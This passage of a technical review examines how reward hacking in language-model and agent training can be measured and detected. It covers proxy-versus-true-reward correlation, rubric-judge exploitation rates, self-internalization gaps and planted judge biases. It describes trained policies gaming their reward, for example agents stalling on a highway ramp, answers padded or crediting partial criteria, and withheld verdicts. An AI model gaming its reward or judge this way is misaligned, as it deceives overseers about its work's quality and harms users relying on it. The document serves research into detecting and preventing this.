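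Reinforcement learning can do the same by making rare outputs common, as the later epochs of some of Razin and colleagues' runs suggest. A small KL distance gives only limited protection because, as Wahi points out, a small change can reach an exploit that is close to the starting policy. Developers therefore need to measure the true score on new outputs throughout training.

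## Falling correlation between learned and true reward

The correlation between learned reward and true score doesn't depend on the zero or unit of either, unlike the size of the gap between them, so it is an attractive way to check whether the learned reward still tracks the true score. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

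### Across checkpoints and within a batch

There are two ways to compute this correlation. One averages the learned reward and the true score at each checkpoint, then correlates the averages across checkpoints. The other correlates the two scores across individual outputs from a single checkpoint. The results can have opposite signs, as in this invented run with three outputs per checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Learned rewards | True scores | Average learned reward | Average true score |
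|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 4 |

The correlation is 1 within each batch, because the output with the higher learned reward always has the higher true score. It is -1 across checkpoints, because the average learned reward rises while the average true score falls. Pooling all nine outputs gives -0.32, which describes neither relationship.

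If a policy pads its answers a little more at each checkpoint, and the reward model gives padded answers higher scores, the learned reward could rise while quality falls. The two could still be correlated within each batch, because the answers in a batch all have about the same amount of padding, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

Correlation across checkpoints adds little to a plot of the two curves, since any two steadily rising curves correlate strongly. Within-batch correlation is more informative because it shows whether the learned reward still ranks the policy's current outputs correctly, but it misses any change that all the outputs share. It can also look too high if the batch mixes easy and hard prompts, because both scores are higher on the easy ones. Subtracting each prompt's average from both scores removes that effect.

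### Hand-written proxies in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) asked whether reward hacking happens only when a proxy correlates poorly with the real goal. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They used nine hand-written proxies instead of learned rewards, with a second hand-written reward as the true score for each.

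In one traffic simulation, cars merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true reward favored short commutes, and one proxy replaced commute time with average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, but average commute time rose too because the cars on the ramp stayed stopped.

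Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it dropped suddenly, as the agents switched to a different strategy. Each point on their plots is a separately trained agent, so the sudden drops are between agents of different sizes, not within a training run. A smooth trend among weaker agents can therefore be a poor guide to a stronger one. In Riverraid, they also varied the length of training, using a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but further training lowered the true reward.

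Within-batch correlation is the correlation between proxy and true reward across 30 runs of the same checkpoint. It was measured at two checkpoints of an agent, one from the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower at the second checkpoint but usually still high, even where the true reward had collapsed. It was negative only for the proxy that replaced commute time with average speed.

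A likely reason is that an agent's 30 runs differ mostly by chance. Light traffic raises speeds and shortens commutes whatever the agent does, so the two rewards correlate even if the agent's strategy is terrible. Like the padding in the invented example, the strategy is the same in all 30 runs, so its harm barely affects the correlation.

Thirty runs also give a rough estimate of the correlation. If the measured value is 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.85, so a moderate fall between two checkpoints could be noise. Extreme correlations were more informative, as proxies with a very high correlation caused no reward hacking and the one with a negative correlation caused the most.

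Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents without using the true reward. Their detectors compared an agent's action probabilities with those of a smaller, trusted agent in the same situations. Each detector was scored by how often it gave a bad agent a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. On each of five tasks, at least one of the three detectors reached 71%, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Without the true reward, a developer would not know which detector to trust.

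### Legal answers without a verdict

*Better Call Reward* tracked the correlation between proxy and true reward throughout a training run. The proxy was a weighted sum of an answer's citations, legal terms and length, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. The policy, Qwen3-8B, answered yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks. The true reward, which was not used in training, was 1 for a correct answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 if the text contained no verdict.

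Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from about -0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The correlation between them over the latest 128 answers also stayed near zero and ended at -0.020. Each 128-answer window covers four training steps and 16 prompts, so it mixes the two kinds of correlation. The correlation's standard error is about 0.09 even if the answers are independent, so the final value is no evidence of a negative relationship.

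The useful warning was that the correlation between learned and true reward was low from the start. An alarm set to go off when the correlation fell would not have gone off, because it had never been high. Before training, the model was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, so the style of an answer was unlikely to predict whether it was correct.

The flat true reward was misleading too. On the 320 test questions, the starting model gave a verdict 90% of the time. Of all its answers, 50% were right and 40% were wrong, so its average true reward was 0.10. The trained model gave a verdict only 10.9% of the time, with 7.2% of all answers right and 3.7% wrong, and averaged about 0.035. Accuracy fell sharply, but the average barely moved because missing verdicts replaced right and wrong answers in similar numbers. Plotting the share of answers with a verdict would have revealed the problem.

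The paper argues that withholding a verdict is the best response to this proxy, because adding "Answer: Yes" to a long essay doesn't change its score much, while giving only a short answer lowers it. But this shows only that abstaining does at least as well as answering, since an equally long essay that ends with a verdict would score the same.

The limit of 256 tokens per answer probably caused the correlation between learned and true reward to fall. The proxy rewarded longer answers up to about 308 words, more than fits within the limit, and the prompt called for the verdict at the end. Average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, so the limit may have cut off many verdicts. The paper acknowledges that it can't distinguish this from a learned tendency to abstain, and suggests testing the trained model with a higher limit. The model may have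 kept its legal ability. Among answers that contained a verdict, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the later figure is based on only about 35 answers.

The paper also defines a "regret gap", which measures how much of the rise in the proxy reward has no matching rise in the true reward:

$$\mathrm{RG}_t = [\bar r_p(t) - \bar r_p(0)] - \alpha\,[\bar r_t(t) - \bar r_t(0)]$$

Here $\bar r_p$ and $\bar r_t$ are the smoothed proxy and true rewards, and $\alpha$ converts units of true reward into units of proxy reward. $\alpha$ is the slope of the proxy reward against the true reward over the first 10% of training, when the two are supposed to rise together. The regret gap ended at 1.097, so about 1.1 units of proxy reward had no matching improvement in true reward.

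That figure is unreliable because the assumption behind $\alpha$ failed. Accuracy had already dropped sharply by step 45 of 476, within the first 10% of training. The proxy reward rose by about 2.2 in total, so the formula attributes roughly half of that rise to a true reward that hardly changed. It is safer to set the conversion using the spread of both scores among the starting policy's outputs.

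### When outputs become more alike

Within-batch correlation can fall even if the reward model is as good as before. Training often makes a policy's outputs more alike, as with the summaries that all followed one template. Once their learned rewards are close together, random differences in quality make up more of the variation in the true score, and the correlation drops, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

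Suppose the true score rises in a straight line with the learned reward, with the same amount of random scatter at every level. Scale both scores to have a standard deviation of 1 at the start. If their correlation is $r$, the line explains $r^2$ of the variance in the true score and the scatter makes up the remaining $1 - r^2$. Now let the spread of learned rewards shrink to a fraction $u$ of what it was. The line then contributes $r^2u^2$ and the scatter still contributes $1 - r^2$, so the new correlation is

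$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.7$, the correlation falls to 0.44 when $u = 0.5$ and to 0.24 when $u = 0.25$, even though the reward model hasn't changed and a given learned reward predicts true reward as accurately as before. If the spread doubles instead, the correlation rises to 0.89, which could hide a real decline in the reward model.

A developer can therefore measure both the spread and the correlation, then calculate how much of the fall in correlation the spread explains. If the formula predicts 0.44, a measured value of 0.40 is little to worry about, but a value of 0.10 on a few hundred outputs means something else has gone wrong. The formula may predict too large a fall if the outputs have also become more alike in ways that the reward model ignores, because then the scatter shrinks too.

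The slope of the true score against the learned reward is an even simpler check. Range restriction doesn't change it, and in the example it is 0.7 both before and after. For a reward model with simple random noise, this slope is the factor by which regression to the mean shrinks the learned reward. A falling slope means that an extra point of learned reward predicts a smaller increase in true score than before.

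Range restriction could explain some of the fall in correlation that Pan and colleagues measured. It is less likely to explain the legal run, where the correlation was low from the start. Answer lengths in that run bunched up near the token limit, but the numbers of citations and legal terms, which had larger weights in the proxy, became more varied.

### A guarantee based on the starting correlation

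*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses correlation to define reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behavior of a "base policy", usually the one that training starts from. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

This definition is narrower than everyday usage. If the true score rises by 10 points and then loses 6, the run is overoptimized, but it isn't reward hacking in this sense because the policy is still better than at the start. A reward with no correlation to the goal isn't a proxy, which probably excludes the reward in *Better Call Reward*. A reward model that is accurate on the starting policy's outputs always qualifies as a proxy, so passing that test doesn't predict what will happen later.

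The correlation also depends on whose behavior is used to measure it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed and short commutes correlate positively when cars drive roughly as people do, whereas Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation with their own agents. The choice of true reward also matters. In the insulin simulator, Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse.

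Their main theorem gives the least improvement that a starting correlation of $r$ can guarantee. Let $G_{\text{learned}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the gains in learned and true reward, measured in standard deviations among the starting policy's outputs. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{learned}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} - 1\right]$$

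The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the policy has moved, as KL distance does, but gives far more weight to outputs that have become many times more probable. For agents that act over many steps, it is calculated from the ratio between how often the current and original policies reach a situation and take a given action there.

To prove the theorem, we standardize both rewards and subtract $r$ times the true reward from the learned one. On the starting policy's outputs, this difference has mean 0 and variance $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean can change by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ under the new policy. Rearranging this bound gives the theorem.

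Under best-of-n sampling, the guarantee disappears quickly as n grows. The chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ if all the samples differ. Suppose the learned reward is normally distributed. With $r = 0.7$ and 4 samples, the learned reward rises by 1.03 standard deviations and the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.31. The guarantee disappears at 12 samples, a KL distance of only 1.6 nats. With $r = 0.9$, it lasts until nearly 60 samples, or about 3 nats.

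Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived the exact worst case by finding the true reward that would make a given policy look worst while still having correlation $r$ with the proxy:

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge r\,G_{\text{learned}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{learned}}^2}$$

For best-of-4, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.31 to 0.38. But both formulas reach zero at the same point, where $G_{\text{learned}}^2 = (1-r^2)\chi^2$. No proof that uses only the starting correlation can raise the limit of 12 samples, because some true reward has a correlation of 0.7 with the learned reward at the start and still falls below its starting level at best-of-12. Most true rewards with that starting correlation would do better.

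The correlation on the starting policy's outputs is worth measuring before training, but it soon goes out of date, so a developer has to measure it again on new outputs with fresh true scores. A chi-squared estimate can help show when the original measurement is no longer useful, although a few very improbable outputs can dominate the estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues trimmed the most extreme 1% at each end to keep their estimates stable.

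They also used the divergence as a training penalty. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds. The language model's true reward came from a larger reward model, and the gridworld is a simple game about watering tomatoes.

| Task | Starting policy | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | -2.28 | -57.38 | -1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | -12.26 | -29.57 | -11.17 |
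| Insulin dosing (thousands) | -72.6 | -599.0 | -47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five tasks, a proxy that was positively correlated with the true reward at the start led to reward hacking when nothing restrained the policy. The results with the penalty are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength, which a developer without a true reward can't do.

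Liu and colleagues instead trained policies to do well under the worst true reward that the correlation allows. Their policies did better in the worst case than those from the earlier method, and similarly on average. They had no direct measurement of $r$, so they trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. These are training settings and aren't evidence of how good each proxy was.

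### Old labels for a new policy

If the correlation falls by more than range restriction explains, reward-model drift is a likely cause. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat drift as covariate shift, a change in a model's inputs that leaves the correct label for each input unchanged. In summarization, for example, the policy starts to write different summaries, while people's opinion of any given summary stays the same.

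Collecting more labels on the starting policy's outputs doesn't stop the correlation from falling. A reward model of limited size can't match human judgment everywhere, so training gives it the best overall fit to the outputs in its data. Even if that data were unlimited, a different fit would be more accurate on later outputs. In a related result, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proves that a reward model's error on a new kind of text is at most its error on the old kind plus a term that grows with the distance between the two kinds.

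Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the labels it already has, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight for a pair with preferred output $y_w$ and rejected output $y_l$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

Existing comparisons can be reweighted by how much more probable their outputs have become, so a pair counts four times as much if both outputs are now twice as probable. In theory this corrects for the shift without any new labels, but a few pairs soon carry most of the weight. For a policy as far from the initial one as best-of-12, a standard approximation implies that 100,000 weighted comparisons carry about as much information as 2,600 ordinary ones.

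To avoid this, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their language-model experiments. A pair that has become 1,000 times as probable then gets a weight of only 1.007, which removes most of the theoretical correction.

They trained the policy on 100,000 samples at a time, retrained the reward model after each round, and measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. The true score was the win rate, the share of prompts on which a stronger reward model scored the policy's output higher than a reference. For a 1-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, the win rate was 73.6% after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for standard training, averaged over three seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgments, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra steps increased training time by about 19%.

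The new reference point for the KL penalty seems to account for most of the improvement. In single runs, standard training reached 59.6%, moving the reference point without changing the reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The last 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds. They also may not come from the reweighting, because the researchers didn't test retraining with equal weights. The experiments are good evidence that the whole procedure works, but weak evidence that it works by correcting for covariate shift.

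Reweighting also can't teach the reward model to penalize a trick that appears in none of the labeled summaries. New labels can, as they did for the Atari agents.

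## A weak and a strong judge for medical and science answers, 2026

A falling correlation shows that the learned reward no longer tracks the true score, but it doesn't show which errors the policy is exploiting. Errors are easier to locate when each prompt has its own rubric, because the judge gives a separate verdict on every criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) checked a training judge's verdicts criterion by criterion as training went on.

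### Rewards from a checklist

Rubric rewards are common for tasks such as medical advice, where no answer key exists. A typical criterion is "Lists at least three symptoms of X". An LLM judge decides whether an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets each of the $K$ criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,v_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise.

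Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, in four main runs, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. In each domain, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were the same. For the true score, a panel of three then-frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

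The researchers compared the judges with the panel on 1,000 prompts per domain, and with human experts on a separate set of about 3,200 verdicts per domain. They measured agreement with the experts using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with panel, medicine / science | Macro-F1 against experts, medicine / science |
|---|---|---|
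| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | 76.3 / 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% / 92.1% | 80.2 / 80.1 |
| Panel members (each against the other two) | 95–97% / 96–97% | 80–81 / 79–81 |

GPT-OSS-120B is about as accurate as the panel members when measured against the experts' labels, so the panel may be wrong when the two disagree.

### The exploitation rate

At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria that all three panel models reject.

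Consider an invented rubric for a question about a sprained ankle, with five equally weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Judge's verdict, earlier checkpoint | Judge's verdict, later checkpoint | Panel models that reject it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises rest | met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Explains why the ankle swells | met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Lists three signs that call for an X-ray | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
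| Recommends a bandage and says how tight | not met | met | 2 of 3 |
| Says when to return to sport | not met | met | 0 of 3 |

The learned reward rises from 0.4 to 1.0. Of the three newly credited criteria, the whole panel rejects only the one about X-rays, so the exploitation rate is one third. The bandage criterion doesn't count because one panel model accepts it. The whole panel also rejects the swelling criterion, but it doesn't count because it was already credited.

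(The term isn't standard. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), it means the share of all outputs that are wrong but that the judge accepts.)

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, the whole panel rejected about two thirds of newly credited criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates also climbed by about 25 points.

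The weak judge's errors followed a few patterns. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion, such as two items from a required list of three. It credited claims that the answer only implied. It also accepted answers on the right topic that lacked the specific fact. These weaknesses were unintended, unlike the known biases that *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted in its judges.

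A rising exploitation rate can also mean that real improvement has slowed. Suppose the judge newly credits ten criteria, six because the answers improved and four because it made ordinary mistakes on new text. The rate is 40%. If real improvements later fall to two and the mistakes stay at four, the rate rises to 67%, although the policy has not become better at fooling the judge. A developer can check for this by tracking the share of all criteria that the judge wrongly credits. *Rubric Dropout*, which also used GPT-4o-mini as its training judge, found that this share grew during training. That supports the view that the exploitation is real, although slowing improvement may account for part of the rise that Mahmoud and colleagues measured.

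The paper describes its exploitation rate as a conservative lower bound, since a criterion the judge accepted counts as exploited only if every panel model rejects it. But the panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' labels only about as well as a single panel model did (a macro-F1 of about 80), so experts would probably have accepted some of the criteria counted as exploited.

### How much quality the weak judge cost

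As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated the medical checkpoints on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The table shows these scores and the panel's reward in the two weak-judge runs.

| Step | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge | Panel reward, weak judge, medicine | Panel reward, weak judge, science |
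|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.246 | 0.302 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 | 0.332 | 0.330 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.365 | 0.353 |
| 250 | 0.291 | 0.307 | 0.379 | 0.357 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 | 0.379 | 0.355 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.360 | 0.353 |

Under the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200. The paper says the score had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the loss calculated from the paper's scores is about a fifth. Under the strong judge, the score kept rising until step 350 and ended at 0.316, close to its peak.

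In both weak-judge runs, the learned reward was highest at the last checkpoint, although the panel's reward had stopped rising. In medicine, the panel's reward fell modestly, by about a seventh of its gain. In science, it plateaued, varying by about a hundredth after step 250 and ending almost at its peak. An exploitation rate of 75% can therefore occur while the true score is flat, because the rate describes only the newest credits.

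The length limit may have caused part of the medical decline. Answers in that run grew to 4.1 times their original length, averaging roughly 8,600 characters, which is about as much English text as the training limit of 2,000 tokens allows. If the evaluation used the same limit, it probably cut off many answers from late in training.

*Rubric Dropout* found a much larger loss in science with the same training judge. It trained a newer 8-billion-parameter model and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. Under that judge, the model's score on a research question benchmark fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Late in the run, every science answer reached the length limit. Removing a random half of the criteria from the reward at each step reduced the fall to about 16 points without lowering the peak.

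### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a way to detect the peak without a panel. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write an answer. They then compute how probable that answer is under the same policy with and without the rubric in the prompt. The "self-internalization gap" is the average difference in log-probability per token:

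$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\Bigl[\log\pi_t(y_i \mid x_i) - \log\pi_t(y_i \mid x_i, C_i)\Bigr], \qquad y_i \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x_i, C_i)$$

Here $C_i$ is the rubric for prompt $x_i$, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $N$ is the number of prompts. Apart from the division by length, the value is minus the KL distance between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it, so it is normally negative. At -0.5, the policy gives each token about 61% as much probability without the rubric as with it, on a geometric average. The value rises towards 0 as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing the rubric.

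Exploitation plausibly stops this rise. A policy prompted to list three warning signs will usually list three, but if training rewards answers that list two, the complete answer becomes no more likely, or even less likely.

Across the checkpoints of each main run, the self-internalization gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. The position of the peak is better evidence than a correlation across checkpoints. Under the weak judge, the gap and the panel's reward both peaked in mid-training.

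| Policy size | Peak of self-internalization gap | Peak of panel reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | step 250 | step 250 |
| 14 billion | step 200 | step 200 |
| 32 billion | step 325 | step 400 |

Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the peak of the learned reward. The gap's peak was a good signal for choosing checkpoints, but the possible losses in these runs were small. The 32-billion-parameter policy performed best at its final checkpoint, so that run had not yet shown a lasting decline for the signal to detect.

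The gap would also close if the policy became worse at following a rubric it can see. To rule this out, the researchers had the panel grade the answers written with the rubric in view. In the medical run, these scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, far above the 0.38 the policy reached without the rubric. Longer answers don't explain the signal either, because answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

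A follow-up paper, *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), turned a similar quantity into a training method. A frozen copy of the starting model is given the rubric, and the policy learns to match that copy's token probabilities without being given the rubric itself. This improved medical scores by 6.1 points on average with no judge in training, compared with 5.9 for reinforcement learning with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A developer who trains this way presumably could no longer use the gap as an independent check, because training changes it directly.

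### The same judges without the rubric

The panel, HealthBench and the self-internalization gap all depend on rubrics, so they could miss a fault that the rubrics don't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in the strong-judge medical run, the healthier of the two medical runs by every measure so far. The three panel models compared answers from the starting model and the final checkpoint on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without.

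The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both panels reached a majority verdict on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel with the rubric preferred the trained model and the panel without it preferred the starting model.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how these ratings changed from the starting model to the final checkpoint, on prompts like those in the training dataset and on HealthBench.

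| Quality | Training-style prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | -0.85 | -0.42 |
| Conciseness | -2.91 | -1.38 |
| Relevance | -1.10 | -0.27 |
| Safety | -0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | -1.02 | -0.24 |

If the judges' verdict without a rubric is the true score, the strong-judge run made the model worse while the learned reward, the panel's reward and the HealthBench score all rose. The self-internalization gap also peaked near the end of this run, so it would not have been a reason to stop early. At the end of all four main runs, judges without a rubric preferred the starting model to the trained one. The trained model came closest to parity in the science run with the strong judge, where it won 37.6% of comparisons.

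The name "rubric-free" is slightly misleading, because the judges still had written instructions. They were told to rate conciseness among other qualities, to pay special attention to false claims, and to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Judges given a neutral request for the better answer might have preferred the starting model less often. The result was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 57% of the prompts for which both panels reached a majority verdict.

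### Missing penalties or the way points add up

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics put too much emphasis on what to include and too little on what to avoid. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer, but they can hardly list every way it could be bloated or subtly false.

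The policy's behavior fits this explanation. During training, the share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims increased.

The paper acknowledges that these are correlations, and it includes no training run on a rubric with more penalties to test whether quality recovered. One of its results also complicates the explanation. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence criteria made more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. The answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. About half the total weight was also on criteria that require a specific statement, which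 padding alone can't satisfy.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) ran the missing kind of experiment and reached a different explanation. It argues that the problem is the weighted sum, which lets a policy offset missing the one decision that matters with easy points elsewhere. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured two true scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly rather than buried in text. Each result for a trained model is an average over three seeds.

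| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if every criterion is met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion asking for a direct, relevant answer | 34.2 | 33.7 |

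Replacing only the weighted sum with another way of combining the criteria recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum is part of the cause. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness, so excess length is probably a symptom.

The last row of the paper's results suggests that the medical criteria contributed to the loss, although the paper says they did not. Adding one missing criterion recovered nearly as much as grouping the existing ones. The paper discounts this result because the new criterion nearly duplicates the appropriateness test, but the result is still what one would expect if the rubrics had left something out. With the extra criterion, the paper's full method, which rewrites the groups and adds conditions that void them, reached 43.1, still 11 points below the starting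 model. The experiments therefore support both explanations, but together these leave much of the loss unexplained.

The timing differs too. In a repeat of the weighted-sum runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, while in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge medical run, the panel's reward kept rising until about step 250. The models and training settings differ, but the contrast suggests that the choice of true score can determine whether the score peaks late or falls from the start.

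### Rubric-free judges as the true score

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also asked two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, to compare answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the starting model to one trained on the weighted sum, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
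| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges' verdicts match Mahmoud and colleagues' result in medicine, but they are almost opposite on the same science answers. The trained model's science answers were more complete and less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra content worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A developer who used only one judge as the true score would have recorded either a great success or a clear failure, depending on the judge.

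People's preferences are also biased. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. *JudgmentBench* (2026) estimated that about 66% of its annotators' above-chance preference for better outputs was associated with length. This bias normally favors longer answers, so it can't explain why judges preferred the starting model's shorter ones, but it could hide the same kind of decline from a developer who relies on a simple preference vote.

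Some evidence also favors rubrics. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared automatic evaluations of health answers with the ratings of six experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a structured rubric scored 0.876 and a holistic method already used in industry scored 0.291. But nothing in the comparison suggests that the answers came from a policy trained against the rubric, so it doesn't show that the rubric would stay accurate under optimization.

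Human experts could settle much of this by comparing the trained model's answers with the starting model's, but neither paper reports such a comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues' expert labels covered older GPT-4 answers and single criteria, not overall quality. Their main policies had only 7 billion parameters. They trained once per setting, so their error bars reflect the choice of evaluation prompts, not variation between runs. Rezaei and colleagues found a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points across three seeds at the peak of a similar medical setup. Chance is therefore unlikely to produce a reversal as large as the one between judging with and without the rubric, but a peak that beats later checkpoints by a point or two could still move with another seed.

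## Dating the start of exploitation in controlled runs, 2026

In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the exploitation rate under the weak judge was already at least 39% when first measured, so the runs don't show when exploitation began. Other researchers have made the onset measurable by planting a known error in the reward and tracking when the policy starts to use it.

### A judge with a planted bias

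*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces a training environment called CHERRL, in which two LLM judges score every answer. One grades the answer against a rubric, and the other only checks for a planted feature, such as praise of the answer itself. The reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\,b$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1, $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. Training pushes up $J_{\text{biased}}$, the learned reward. The rubric score alone, or clean reward, is the true score.

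The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. They planted one of four biases in each run, which makes eight combinations:

- Lexical: certain words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.
- Tone: a polite or reassuring closing remark.
- Self-praise: a statement that the answer meets the request well.
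- Format: a fixed structure, such as exactly three sections.

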